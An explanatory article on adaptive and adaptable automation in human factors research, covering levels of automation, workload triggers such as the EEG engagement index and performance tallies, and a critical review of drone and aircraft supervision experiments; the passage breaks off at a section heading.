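# Adaptive and Adaptable Automation, and Delegation Interfaces Such as Playbook

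## What is the difference between adaptive and adaptable automation?

Automation gives a machine work that a person would otherwise do. In most systems, a designer decides how to divide the work before anyone uses the system. Adaptive and adaptable automation let that division change during use. Adaptive automation changes its own share of the work based on signals about the operator, the task or the situation, while adaptable automation leaves the change to the operator. Research on both is part of human factors, the study of how people work with machines. This research began largely with aircraft cockpits and later spread to uncrewed vehicles.

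For example, an operator might supervise three drones that fly their own routes and send back pictures. The operator labels each picture as a tank, a truck or nothing of interest, while also answering the radio and rerouting any drone that meets an obstacle. The control station has good but imperfect image-recognition software. For ten minutes the pictures arrive at a comfortable four a minute. Then the drones reach a town, and the rate rises to fifteen a minute.

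With static automation, the designer decides in advance what the software does. For example, it might suggest a label for each picture and wait for the operator to confirm it. It works the same way when the rate rises from four pictures a minute to fifteen, so the queue grows, and the operator starts confirming labels without looking at the pictures or stops answering the radio.

An adaptive station has a trigger, which is a signal and a rule for acting on it. The signal here could be the number of unlabelled pictures in the queue. When there are more than ten, the software enters labels itself, and when there are fewer than three, it goes back to suggesting them. The operator gets help without asking for it and may not notice that the software has stopped waiting for confirmation.

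An adaptable station does nothing new until the operator gives an order. The operator sees the queue building and tells the software to label everything from the second and third drones but leave the first drone's pictures alone, because that drone is over the street that matters. A rule based only on queue length could not divide the work this way. But the operator has to notice the problem, think of the order and give it during the busiest minute of the mission.

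### The level, and who may change it

At the end of that minute, the adaptive and the adaptable station may be doing almost the same thing, with software labelling pictures on its own, but they differ in who made the change. The level of automation is how much of a task the machine does and how far it may act without the person's consent. People often confuse this level with the authority to change it, perhaps because "adaptive" sounds like "more automatic". An adaptable system can run at a very high level all day because its operator prefers it, and an adaptive one can spend most of a mission close to manual control. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* calls the authority to switch levels "invocation authority", which can lie with the operator, with the computer, or with both through suggestions and approvals.

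Writers disagree about which systems count as adaptable. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a review for the US Army, classify an ordinary autopilot as static even though the pilot can switch it on and off, because what it does once engaged stays the same. Others call the same autopilot adaptable because the pilot can change its setting at any time. Both readings are defensible, since an on-off switch lets the operator choose the level of automation but offers only two levels, while the systems that researchers build and call "adaptable" offer much more choice.

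### Levels and functions

The idea of a level of automation comes from work on supervisory control, in which a computer handles a machine's moment-to-moment control while a person sets goals, watches, and occasionally steps in. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied supervisory control of underwater vehicles and manipulator arms and set out a scale of ten levels that the field has used ever since. The table gives the scale as later papers usually repeat it, illustrated with the drone pictures.

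| Level | What the computer does | With a drone picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator labels it from scratch |
| 2 | Offers all the options | It lists every possible label |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It shows the two likeliest labels |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It shows one label, and the operator enters it or another |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It enters the label when the operator presses "accept" |
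| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | It enters the label after five seconds unless the operator stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It enters the label and reports it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | It enters the label and keeps a log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | It reports only the labels that its own rules pick out |
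| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | It enters the label and the operator has no part in it |

The steps between levels are uneven. If the operator is too busy to respond, the computer does not act at level 5 but does at level 6. From level 7 upwards the computer always acts, and the levels differ mostly in how much it tells the person. A level number also means little unless the scale is specified. *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a different ten-level scale, by McDaniel for fighter aircraft, in which level 6 requires the pilot's consent before the machine acts, as level 5 does in the table.

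A single ladder of automation levels also can't describe a task whose parts are automated to different degrees. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each can be anywhere between manual and automatic. The drone station might point its cameras and rank the pictures automatically, but only suggest a label and leave the operator to send every report to headquarters. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes a real case, the US missile defence system THAAD, which intercepts ballistic missiles. Its first three functions are highly automated, but a person controls the fourth.

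It matters which function the machine takes over, because people catch some kinds of machine error much better than others. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report an experiment by Rovira and colleagues (2007) in which participants picked out the most dangerous enemy unit on a simulated battlefield and chose a friendly unit to engage it. Some received only information, such as distances, about the possible pairings. Others received advice, which was a ranked list of all the pairings, the top three, or the single best one. Correct advice made decisions faster and more accurate, and accuracy rose more the closer the advice came to naming one answer. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell sharply in all three advice groups but not in the information-only group. The drop was larger when the aid was right 80 percent of the time than when it was right 60 percent of the time; participants who had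 learned to rely on the better aid were less ready for its errors.

The three authors conclude from results like these that designers can heavily automate the gathering and analysis of information, but should automate decisions only moderately when lives are at stake and the software is fallible. This advice helps designers choose a fixed level, but it does not help the drone operator who faces fifteen pictures a minute. A system can also change more than its share of the work during use. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) point out that it can show a stressed user less detail, or deliver a message by sound instead of on the screen. Miller and Parasuraman had already redefined a level of automation in 2007, in terms of who may do what within each task.

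### Why fixed levels came to seem inadequate

Bainbridge (1983), writing mainly about process plants, described the arrangement that first worried people, in which designers automate normal operation and expect the operator to take over when conditions become abnormal. The operator therefore takes over when the process is most difficult, after hours of only watching it. Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997), classify supervisory control, monitoring and passive information processing as "out of the loop" work, whether the operator is waiting to intervene in a process or accepting and rejecting a computer's actions.

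An operator in that position can become complacent, checking the automation less often than its reliability warrants. The operator can also lose situation awareness, the grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Wickens, writing in Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, connects the two problems through memory. People remember actions they chose themselves better than actions chosen for them, so an operator who only watches has a less complete picture of events even when paying attention. Manual skill can also fade. According to Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, most pilots of highly automated aircraft often flew by hand because they feared losing their basic flying skills.

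The remaining complaint concerns mental workload, the demand that a job places on a person's limited attention and thought. Workload varies over a mission, and fixed automation can make the variation worse. Earl Wiener, who studied airline cockpits, called such automation "clumsy" because it helps in cruise, when the crew has time to spare, and adds work during the final descent, when a change of runway forces the crew to reprogram the flight computer. Automating a critical task may not save any attention. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues quote McDaniel's argument that a pilot who continuously watches an automated critical function can step in within about one second of a failure, while a pilot busy with something else needs several seconds, which is too long for some aircraft to survive. The pilot therefore has to keep watching. Too little work is also dangerous. *Triggering adaptive automation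 in naval command and control* describes the aim as keeping the operator's workload within a proper band, since attention slips when workload is below the band and fails when it is above.

When these arguments were first made, the experimental evidence against fixed automation was weaker than their confidence suggests. Wickens and Kessel (1981) had participants look for sudden changes in the behaviour of a tracking task, and those who only monitored were slower to notice than those who were also steering. Idaszak (1989) found the same in a simulated industrial process, though the passive group was also watching a nature film and had to answer questions about it. Fuld, Liu and Wickens (1987) found the reverse in a task of sorting customers into queues, where people spotted wrong assignments better when they believed a computer had made them. But the participants were seeing a replay of their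 own earlier session, so they had met the hard cases before. Kibbe and Wilson (1989) found that automation had no effect on what people retained from a cockpit display. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, who review all four studies, suspected that the deficit might be confined to tracking and similar continuous control, and called for more research before anyone generalised.

Later work also suggests that the drawbacks of automation are not inevitable. In the 2013 article, Wickens warns against the standard picture, in which more automation improves routine performance and lowers workload but worsens awareness and the response to failure. In a 2010 analysis by Wickens and colleagues, systems with more automation and better routine performance did not necessarily produce a worse response when the automation failed. Good displays may explain part of the difference, as may training that leads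 people to expect failures.

There were other remedies besides varying the level of automation. Kaber and Endsley proposed a level in the middle of the scale, so that the operator stays involved in the work. Unlike a middle setting or a better display, varying the level addresses the problem that the right level at four pictures a minute is the wrong one at fifteen.

### Where the terms come from

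In 1951 Paul Fitts published a list of what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people, and designers took from it the habit of dividing a job between the two permanently. The alternative is to let the division change. In Hancock and colleagues, Parasuraman traces this idea to the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider in 1960, while Hancock credits William Rouse with first working it out systematically for people and machines. Rouse's proposal dates from 1976, but pilots first heard of it in 1974 and 1975, and by his later account their responses ranged from "thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule". Early papers called the approach "adaptive aiding" or "adaptive function allocation". The US Navy then funded a research programme on intelligent cockpits, which drew its theory from the 1992 report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues and produced the first steady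 supply of experiments.

None of this distinguished between automation that switches by itself and automation that the user switches. The 1992 report illustrates adaptive automation with a pilot who controls a process manually when workload is moderate and hands it to the machine when workload peaks. Under current definitions, this is adaptable automation because the pilot makes the switch.

The distinction between adaptive and adaptable automation comes from office software, where Reinhard Oppermann drew it in 1994. Oppermann, Rashev and Kinshuk restate it in *Adaptability and Adaptivity in Learning Systems*: adaptable systems let the user change their settings, while adaptive systems change themselves according to their assumptions about what the user needs. They also describe three arrangements between these extremes. The system may announce a change and then make it, it may suggest changes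 for the user to choose from, or the user may decide on a change and have the system's tools carry it out.

They think the better choice depends on who can judge what the user needs. For office software they favour adaptable features, because the user knows the goal and has reason to dislike being monitored. For teaching software they favour adaptive features, because students often misjudge what they have understood and will finish the course before learning to adjust the program. They add that novices hardly ever change such settings and that experienced users change them only a little. Operators who are allowed to change the level of automation may therefore not do so.

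Mark Scerbo adopted the two terms for automation research in a 2001 review, and by 2006 the distinction was established enough for Prinzel and Kaber to organise a NASA literature review around it, *Adaptive and Adaptable Automation Design* (2006). Miller and Parasuraman then made the fullest case for adaptable automation in *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation* (2007). They compared static and adaptive automation with the way a human supervisor delegates work to subordinates, in as much or as little detail as the situation requires, and argued that machines should take instructions in the same way. Their prototype, Playbook, was an interface based on a sports team's plays.

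Researchers still use the two terms inconsistently. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority* applies "adaptive" to every case, even when the person does the switching. So does Christopher Miller, the main developer of Playbook, in a report titled *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*. Readers who see a claim that "adaptive automation" helped operators therefore need to check who did the switching. Experiments also make up only a small part of the literature. Vogl and colleagues retrieved 133 articles on aviation research from 2014 to 2023 for full review, and only 13 of them put adaptive automation to use. Most of the others were literature reviews, design specifications or conceptual papers.

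### What the experiments measure

Experimenters can readily measure task performance by counting correctly labelled pictures, missed targets or seconds taken, but these measures don't show how hard a person worked. Two drone operators with the same score may be working at very different intensities, and the one closer to their limit will fail first when something else happens. Experimenters therefore measure mental workload separately, most often with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire published by Hart and Staveland in 1988. Participants rate the task they have just finished for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. The ratings are easy to collect and capture something only the participant knows, but they come after the task and reduce a whole trial to a few numbers. In the study reported in *A Bio-Cybernetic System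 for Adaptive Automation*, the equipment sampled participants' brain activity continuously and used it to switch the automation during the task, while participants completed the NASA-TLX after each trial. Such a rating cannot show whether help arrived at the minute the person needed it. Average workload can even stay the same when adaptive automation works as intended, reducing the peaks and filling the quiet periods.

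A secondary task follows workload more closely in time. The participant does the main job and, when there is attention to spare, responds to a signal such as a light or a tone. Slower or missed responses indicate that the main job leaves little attention to spare. However, the extra task adds to the workload it is meant to measure. It also registers only the kind of attention it competes for, so a listening task may reveal little about an operator whose eyes are overloaded. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest using duties that a soldier already has, such as answering the radio. This avoids adding work but still measures only the kind of attention those duties require.

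Researchers usually measure situation awareness with probes, which are questions about the current state of things. Most of this research follows Mica Endsley's three-part account of awareness, which distinguishes perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean and projecting what comes next. In a simulation that Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe, one person identified targets from an uncrewed aircraft, found new routes for a ground robot and answered messages, some of which were yes-or-no probes. These covered perception and comprehension but not projection. Participants who guess will get about half of such questions right on average, and those with time to look at the display can find answers they didn't already know. In Endsley's own technique, researchers stop the simulation and blank the screens before asking questions, which prevents participants from looking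 up the answers but interrupts their work. Kibbe and Wilson asked their questions after the end of a run, which avoids the interruption but tests memory instead, so their finding of no effect is hard to interpret.

The same simulation included a change-detection task, in which participants had to report when icons on a map occasionally changed. People often miss such changes when their attention is elsewhere, so the score indicates whether they are keeping up with the map during the task. It doesn't measure whether they understand what a change means. An operator can see a new icon appear and fail to realise that it blocks the robot's route. In this experiment, a low change-detection score also switched the automation on, so a later improvement in that score is weaker evidence of better general awareness than an improvement on the separate questions.

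Complacency is harder to measure than any of these, because it means checking the automation less than its reliability warrants, and few experiments work out how much checking that is. Most introduce failures in the automation and count how many the participants miss, as Rovira and colleagues did with wrong advice. But an operator can also miss a failure because of overload, or by bad luck while checking at a sensible rate. Eye-tracking helps by showing whether the operator looked. Experiments also need failures frequent enough to count, whereas the automation that people trust too much in practice may go months without one.

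## How does an adaptive system decide when to change its level?

An adaptive system must estimate how well the operator is coping while the work is still going on, because it uses the estimate to decide whether to change its level of automation. It takes a measurement, makes the estimate from it, and changes the level if the estimate has crossed a threshold. It then measures again, and the new measurement includes the effect of any change.

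De Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control*, compare this loop with an engine controller on an aeroplane. The aeroplane gets lighter as it burns fuel, so the controller must feed the engines less to hold the same speed. Similarly, an adaptive system adjusts the division of work as the operator's capacity varies. The comparison makes the problem look easier than it is, because nobody can calculate an operator's spare capacity the way engineers can calculate an aeroplane's mass.

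The drone station described earlier measures the queue of unlabelled pictures, and its rule treats a long queue as a sign of an overloaded operator. The queue is easy to count, but the operator's state is hard to infer from the count. A long queue may mean that the operator is letting it grow for a minute to deal with a radio call, and a short one may mean that the operator is accepting labels without looking at the pictures.

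### Five kinds of trigger

Following a 1992 review by Parasuraman and colleagues, researchers usually sort the triggers for changing level into five kinds: critical events, operator performance, operator physiology, models of the operator, and combinations of these.

A critical event is an outside event that designers have listed in advance. On a warship, it might be an aircraft coming within a set distance before the crew has identified it. The system can respond with almost no delay, and the ship's computer can often predict when the aircraft will come within that distance. The typical false alarm brings help the crew doesn't need because it is already dealing with the aircraft. The trigger also fails to respond to events the designers did not foresee, or when an operator is struggling with many small, noncritical tasks.

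Performance triggers use the operator's results, such as reaction times or the share of targets found. In the reconnaissance simulation in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, software took over target identification if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the changes on a map. Such measures take between tens of seconds and many minutes to register a problem. *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design* (Prinzel, 2003) repeats Mark Scerbo's objection that such a system would be "entirely reactive", since it helps only after the work has begun to go wrong. It can also raise a false alarm when the score falls for a reason other than overload, such as inexperience or a sensible decision to put the task aside. And it fails to detect overload in an operator who keeps the score up by working extremely hard.

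Performance is also hard to score outside a laboratory. Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001) point out in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation* that an operator who mostly watches a machine does very little that a system could score. At sea, nobody knows for certain which ships and aircraft the operator has identified correctly. De Greef and Arciszewski therefore had the computer build its own picture of the surrounding ships and aircraft, and counted its disagreements with the operator's picture. A growing number of disagreements suggests that the operator is falling behind, though the computer could also be wrong. They added reaction times as a second measure because neither measure worked well alone. Significant events were rare, and reaction times varied widely.

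Physiological triggers use signals from the body, such as brain waves, heart rhythm, pupil size and blinking. These signals are available even when the operator isn't pressing anything, so they suit jobs that consist mostly of watching. The body responds only after the workload has risen, though the delay can be just seconds. The typical false alarm occurs when an operator responds to a harder task by trying harder, and so shows signs of high workload while performing well. The signals also don't show which task is causing the effort or whether the operator's answers are right. In 2007, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo judged that nobody had yet reliably shown that the sensors could work in rugged field conditions.

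An adaptive system can use a model of the operator to predict workload from the tasks, without measuring the person. De Greef and Arciszewski used Mark Neerincx's model, which has three factors: how much of the time the person is occupied, how demanding the thinking is, and how often the person has to switch between tasks. A common rule of thumb is that people should be occupied for no more than 70 to 80 percent of the available time. De Greef and Arciszewski estimated the three factors from the number of ships and aircraft in range and the number that were hostile, suspect or unknown. In their test, eighteen students defended a simulated ship with 9, 19 or 34 contacts around it, and rated their workload higher at each step. The number of contacts behaving in a hostile way also rose, so the test cannot separate the two effects.

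A model has no delay, and with a mission plan it can predict a busy period before it starts. But it makes the same prediction for everyone, so it will raise a false alarm for an expert who is coping easily and miss a tired operator who is struggling on a quiet day.

Hybrid triggers combine several of these signals. De Greef and Arciszewski used performance and the model together to detect general overload, and kept critical events as a separate backup trigger, because an operator who has plenty of time can still overlook one missile. Waszkiewicz (2021) combined a performance score, a brain-wave index and NASA-TLX ratings using fuzzy logic, a method for reasoning with graded descriptions such as "fairly high". A hybrid that requires its signals to agree will raise fewer false alarms, but it will miss more real cases and react only as fast as its slowest signal. The designer must decide in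 advance what the system does when the signals disagree, for instance when the brain waves indicate strain but the performance score is excellent.

### The engagement index

The best-known physiological trigger comes from NASA's Langley Research Center. It uses the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. Software separates the signal into frequency bands and measures the power in each. The engagement index is

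$$E = \frac{\beta}{\alpha + \theta}$$

where theta (θ) is the power between 4 and 8 cycles per second, alpha (α) the power between 8 and 13, and beta (β) the power between 13 and 22. Beta tends to rise with arousal, while theta and alpha tend to rise as attention slackens. To take invented numbers, a person with a beta power of 6, an alpha power of 8 and a theta power of 4 has an index of 0.5. If beta rises to 7 and alpha drops to 6, the index becomes 0.7. Because it is a ratio, the index does not change if the whole signal becomes stronger or weaker.

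Alan Pope and two colleagues chose this formula in the mid-1990s by testing four candidate indices in a feedback loop. Participants used a joystick to correct a drifting target, and the computer switched this tracking task between manual and automatic control. Under negative feedback, a rising index switched the task to automatic, giving the participant less to do, and a falling index switched it back to manual. An index that really follows engagement should then stay near the middle, with frequent switches. Positive feedback reversed the rule, so a rising index switched the task to manual, which should push the index up further. Beta over alpha plus theta behaved most as the theory predicted.

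The study had only six participants. Freeman (1995), in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, repeated it with 36, divided among three indices: the full ratio, beta over alpha, and one over alpha. The computer averaged the index over 40 seconds and updated it every two seconds. Only the full ratio produced consistently more switches under negative feedback. The other two produced, if anything, more switches under positive feedback.

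Frequent switching was a sign that the loop worked in these experiments, but it would be much less welcome in a cockpit. The rule also depended only on whether the index was rising or falling, not on its level. A participant whose index had just begun to fall from a very high value would therefore get the manual task back, which is the wrong response if that person is overloaded. Negative feedback should have held beta power fairly steady, but beta power rose as much in its automatic periods as in the manual periods of positive feedback. Freeman suspected that this happened because the rule did not use the level of the index. He recommended trying rules that do, and varying the length of the average, the size of change that causes a switch, and the time between updates.

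### Why loops oscillate

In this invented example, a drone station estimates the operator's load on a scale from 0 to 100. While the drone is over the town, the load is 65 if the operator labels the pictures and 45 if the software does. The table shows what happens with a single threshold at 60 and with separate thresholds for raising and lowering the level.

| Reading | One threshold at 60 | Raise above 60, lower below 40 |
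|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load 65, so the level goes up | Load 65, so the level goes up |
| 2 | Load 45, so the level goes down | Load 45, no change |
| 3 | Load 65, so the level goes up | Load 45, no change |
| 4 | Load 45, so the level goes down | Load 45, no change |

With one threshold, the station switches at every reading even though the mission has not changed, because its help brings the load below the threshold and removing the help brings the load back up. With two thresholds, this cycle continues only if the load is above the upper threshold without help and below the lower one with it. That cannot happen if the gap between the thresholds is at least as large as the drop that the help produces, which is 20 points here. Engineers call such a gap hysteresis, and household thermostats have one for the same reason.

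Random variation causes oscillation too. If the load is steady at 58 but single readings scatter by about 5 points, some will land above 60 by chance. Random scatter shrinks with the square root of the number of readings averaged, so averaging 20 independent readings would reduce it to about one point. Successive EEG readings resemble one another, so averaging them reduces the scatter less.

Averaging also makes the system slower to respond. With a 40-second window, the average reflects only half of a sudden jump after 20 seconds. A station with three levels may then overshoot by raising its level twice, because after the first change the average still contains earlier readings and stays above the threshold. By the time the average catches up, the operator has too little to do, and the station can overshoot in the same way when it lowers the level. One remedy is to discard the old readings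 after every change.

### Drift towards high automation

A wide gap between the thresholds for raising and lowering the level of automation prevents oscillation but can leave the system stuck at a high level. The US Air Force Research Laboratory encountered this problem in a simulation in which one person supervised several uncrewed aircraft. The computer scored the participant on five types of task and used the scores to set the level of automation for one of them, image analysis. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, report that the level went up more often than it came down. They attribute this to the automation already improving performance at the high level, which makes the standard for lowering the level hard to meet.

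For example, suppose a drone station measures performance by the percentage of pictures labeled correctly and on time. Operators normally reach 80 percent at the low level of automation and 88 percent at the high level, where the software enters the labels and the operator corrects them. A seemingly even-handed rule raises the level when the score is ten points below normal for the current level and lowers it when the score is ten points above.

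Over the town, the operator's score falls to 65 percent and the station raises the level of automation. After the town, the pictures slow to four a minute, and the operator could easily label them all. The operator now has time to check everything and scores 93 percent. But the station lowers the level only at 98 percent, which the operator cannot reach because some of the software's mistakes are too hard to spot, so the level stays high for the rest of the mission. The trigger also cannot detect complacency, because the score combines the work of the person and the machine. If the software alone is right 85 percent of the time, an operator who stops looking will still score 85, which is close enough to normal that the level does not change.

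This drift depends on the designer judging performance against what is normal for each level. If the designer used one fixed standard for all levels, the machine's help would make the operator appear ready to take the work back, and the station would be more likely to switch back and forth between levels.

The Air Force researchers responded by making it easier to lower the level than to raise it. Crystal Miller (2013), an Air Force officer and not the Miller who developed Playbook, describes the rules in a master's thesis, *Evaluation of an Adaptive Automation Trigger Based on Task Performance*. Each type of task had a three-second range of expected completion times, based on earlier trials, such as 10 to 13 seconds for analysing an image and 33 to 36 for rerouting an aircraft. The system kept a tally that started at 2. It added a point when a task took longer than expected, subtracted a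 point when a task took less time, and left the tally unchanged when the time fell within the range. The level went up when the tally reached 5 and down when it reached 0, and the tally then returned to 2.

Three slow tasks could therefore raise the level and two fast ones could lower it, with slow and fast tasks cancelling out. The tally works like an averaging window measured in tasks instead of seconds. Resetting it discards the old evidence, so a single quick or slow task can't reverse a recent change. The tally also delays changes. A 15-minute trial contained about 74 scored tasks, or one every 12 seconds, so it typically took at least half a minute of poor performance to raise the level. Ruff and Calhoun report that the new rule kept participants at lower levels, although the number and timing of changes still varied widely between participants.

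Participants discovered another weakness in the tally. It treated all tasks alike, so a person could keep the level low by quickly finishing easy tasks and neglecting difficult ones. To fix this, Miller gave each task a weight. She divided the task's priority by the number of times it occurred in a trial, doubled the result and dropped the fraction. For the "red airplane" task, which tested whether participants noticed a change, this gives 2 × 45 ÷ 17 = 5.29, or 5 points. The last two columns of the table show how much influence each task has over a whole trial if every task counts towards the tally.

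| Task | Priority | Times per trial | Points each | Influence with weights | Influence without weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red airplane | 45 | 17 | 5 | 44% | 23% |
| Mission planning | 30 | 10 | 6 | 31% | 14% |
| Image analysis | 15 | 30 | 1 | 16% | 41% |
| Health check | 10 | 17 | 1 | 9% | 23% |

Dividing by frequency brings each task's total influence close to its priority, and the easy health checks lose more than half of their influence. But the weights also partly reduce the averaging. The weighted tally started at 4 and changed the level at 0 or 8, so from the starting point, one slow response to a red airplane could raise the level and one fast response could lower it. The new limits were equally far from the starting point, which removed the built-in preference for lowering the level.

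Miller compared the two rules with 32 volunteers, each of whom used only one. Overall performance did not differ significantly between the groups, but those using the weighted rule were significantly less surprised by what the automation did, perhaps because its changes followed the tasks they had been told mattered most.

### Changing something other than the level

A system that detects overload can respond without taking work away from the operator. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, distinguish four things a system can change: who does a task, when it happens, how the system and the user exchange information, and what information the system presents. Levels of automation mostly describe who does the task.

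Many familiar devices make the other kinds of change. A phone can change when it interrupts its owner by going silent during meetings in their calendar. Modern airliners hold back minor warnings during take-off and landing. A car's map can change what it presents, showing more detail on slow city streets and a wider view on motorways. The Communications Scheduler, an experimental system for soldiers, combined several changes. When it detected high workload, it took over sorting messages, changed their order, and left the less urgent ones for the soldier to fetch later instead of announcing each as it arrived.

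At the drone station, the equivalent would be putting pictures from the important street first in the queue, or holding routine radio messages until the aircraft had passed the town. The operator would still label every picture, so the score would not include the software's labelling. But holding back information is dangerous if the system misjudges what the operator needs, and a display that behaves differently under stress is harder to learn. The timing also depends on an uncertain estimate of whether the operator can be interrupted. Feigh and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Adamczyk, Iqbal and Bailey whose models used physiological measures and a description of the task to predict this with 78 percent accuracy, judged against people's own reports.

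Feigh and colleagues also sort triggers by where the information comes from, rather than into the usual five kinds. The sources are the operator, the system, the environment, the task or mission, and the time or place. Some of these triggers are simple and need no estimate of workload, such as an aircraft reaching a point ten miles before its descent. They observe that researchers had focused on what should start an adaptation and paid less attention to how long it should last and what should end it, even though unexpected autopilot disengagements had already caused accidents.

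## Does automation that adapts itself help its operator?

Most experiments on adaptive automation find that it helps, but the strength of this evidence depends on what the experimenters compare it with. Almost any competent aid beats manual control, so that comparison shows little. A comparison with static automation is more useful because both conditions provide help, but only the adaptive one varies it. Even then, the adaptive system may do better for reasons unrelated to what triggers the changes. It may give more help in total, or the changes themselves may keep people alert.

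### A target-recognition aid that switched itself on

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) used the reconnaissance simulation mentioned earlier, in which one person handles an uncrewed aircraft, a ground robot and radio calls while watching for icons that move on a map. Each five-minute mission included eight such moves.

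They used their first experiment, which had no automation, to set the difficulty. Its 16 participants noticed 35 percent of the moves that happened while they were identifying targets, but only 13 percent while the robot's status bar was flashing to draw their attention. When the number of targets doubled from 10 to 20, the share of moves they noticed while identifying targets fell from 42 to 28 percent. The map score therefore fell as visual work increased, which made it a plausible trigger.

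In the second experiment, another 16 people each completed 12 missions, four in each of three conditions. In the manual condition they did everything themselves. In the static condition, software that found and identified targets came on halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, the same software came on at the halfway point only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four moves. Half of the missions had an easy radio task and half a hard one.

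| Measure | Manual | Static | Adaptive | Adaptive against static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% | Significantly better |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% | No significant difference |
| Time to answer own call sign | 1.51 s | 1.48 s | 1.27 s | Significantly better |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 | Significantly lower |

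The first three rows cover the second half of each mission, and the workload rating covers the whole mission. Participants noticed about 35 percent more map changes with the adaptive aid than with the static one. (The article gives this improvement as 54 percent in one place and 34 percent in another; its own averages support the lower figure.)

These results are weaker support for adaptive automation than they appear to be, because the two automated conditions rarely differed. With the hard radio task, every participant scored below the threshold, so the aid came on for all of them exactly when it would have in the static condition. With the easy radio task, it stayed off for three people the first time and one person the second time. Participants therefore received the same help at the same time as in the static condition in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions. Parasuraman and colleagues repeated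 their analysis without the people for whom the aid had stayed off, and got the same results.

Better timing can't explain the advantage in missions where the timing was identical. The article describes no other difference between the conditions in those missions, so the cause is unclear. It may be chance or participants' expectations of the adaptive missions. The experiment is good evidence that a target-recognition aid frees attention for other tasks, but it gives little reason to think an aid should wait until its operator is struggling.

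Parasuraman and colleagues also argue that adaptation reduced the differences in performance between participants. In the first easy mission, the 13 people who received the aid caught up with the three who had not needed it. But three people are too few to show that the two groups had become equal. The score used to divide them was also imprecise, because it was based on only four map changes, and noticing one by luck would raise it by 25 points.

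The awareness questions have a different problem. Participants in the manual condition probably left many unanswered, since they got only 29.7 percent right and guessing would give about 50 percent. In the first experiment, also without automation, participants had averaged 2.67 correct answers out of four. People may therefore have scored better with automation because they had time to respond, not because they understood the situation better.

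### The Air Force experiments with ALOA

The US Air Force Research Laboratory ran a longer series of experiments on ALOA (Adaptive Levels of Autonomy), the multi-aircraft simulator whose triggers drifted towards high automation. Experimenters can set its level of automation separately for several of the operator's tasks.

Early experiments with fixed levels of automation gave some reason to be careful about changing them. In one, participants assigned targets to aircraft and then rerouted the aircraft to reach them. They finished both tasks faster when the tasks had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. A repeat with a heavier workload again found better performance across several tasks when the levels were similar. Ruff and Calhoun attribute the difference to mode errors, in which a person acts on a mistaken belief about what the automation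 is set to do. An adaptive system that changes the level of only one task will often make the levels dissimilar in this way.

In the first adaptive experiment, however, participants did better at image analysis when its level of automation changed with performance, as described earlier, than when it stayed constant. They preferred the adaptive version and felt that it reduced their workload. They also did better at some of their other tasks, though not all of these gains were statistically significant, according to O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

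The level of automation rose more often than it fell, so participants may have done better simply because they had more automation. The second experiment used the asymmetric rule that made the level easier to lower than to raise, which kept participants at lower levels. They still analysed images faster and more accurately than with static automation. Ratings of situation awareness and workload favoured the adaptive version and ratings of trust favoured the static one, but none of these differences was significant. The result makes the amount of automation a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, since the adaptive version could still raise the level when a participant fell behind.

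Another possible explanation was that the participants did better because changes of level attracted their attention, whether or not the changes matched their needs. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control* by dividing 24 people into two groups. For one group, the level of automation for image analysis followed performance under the asymmetric rule. For the other, it changed as time passed, at a frequency taken from an earlier adaptive experiment. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups.

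It would be easy to read this as proof that the trigger contributes nothing, but the experiment was too small for that. If the groups had 12 people each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{12}+\frac{1}{12}} \approx 0.41$$

standard deviations. The groups would have to differ by about 0.85 standard deviations before the result counted as significant. If the trigger's true benefit were a third of a standard deviation, which would be worth having, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in eight.

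The level also changed significantly more often in the performance-based group, so the groups differed in more than the reason for their changes. Frequent changes could have distracted people and cancelled a benefit from good timing, or kept them alert and hidden a harm. Neither group had a constant level, so similar scores could mean that both kinds of change helped or that neither did.

### Good timing or mere change

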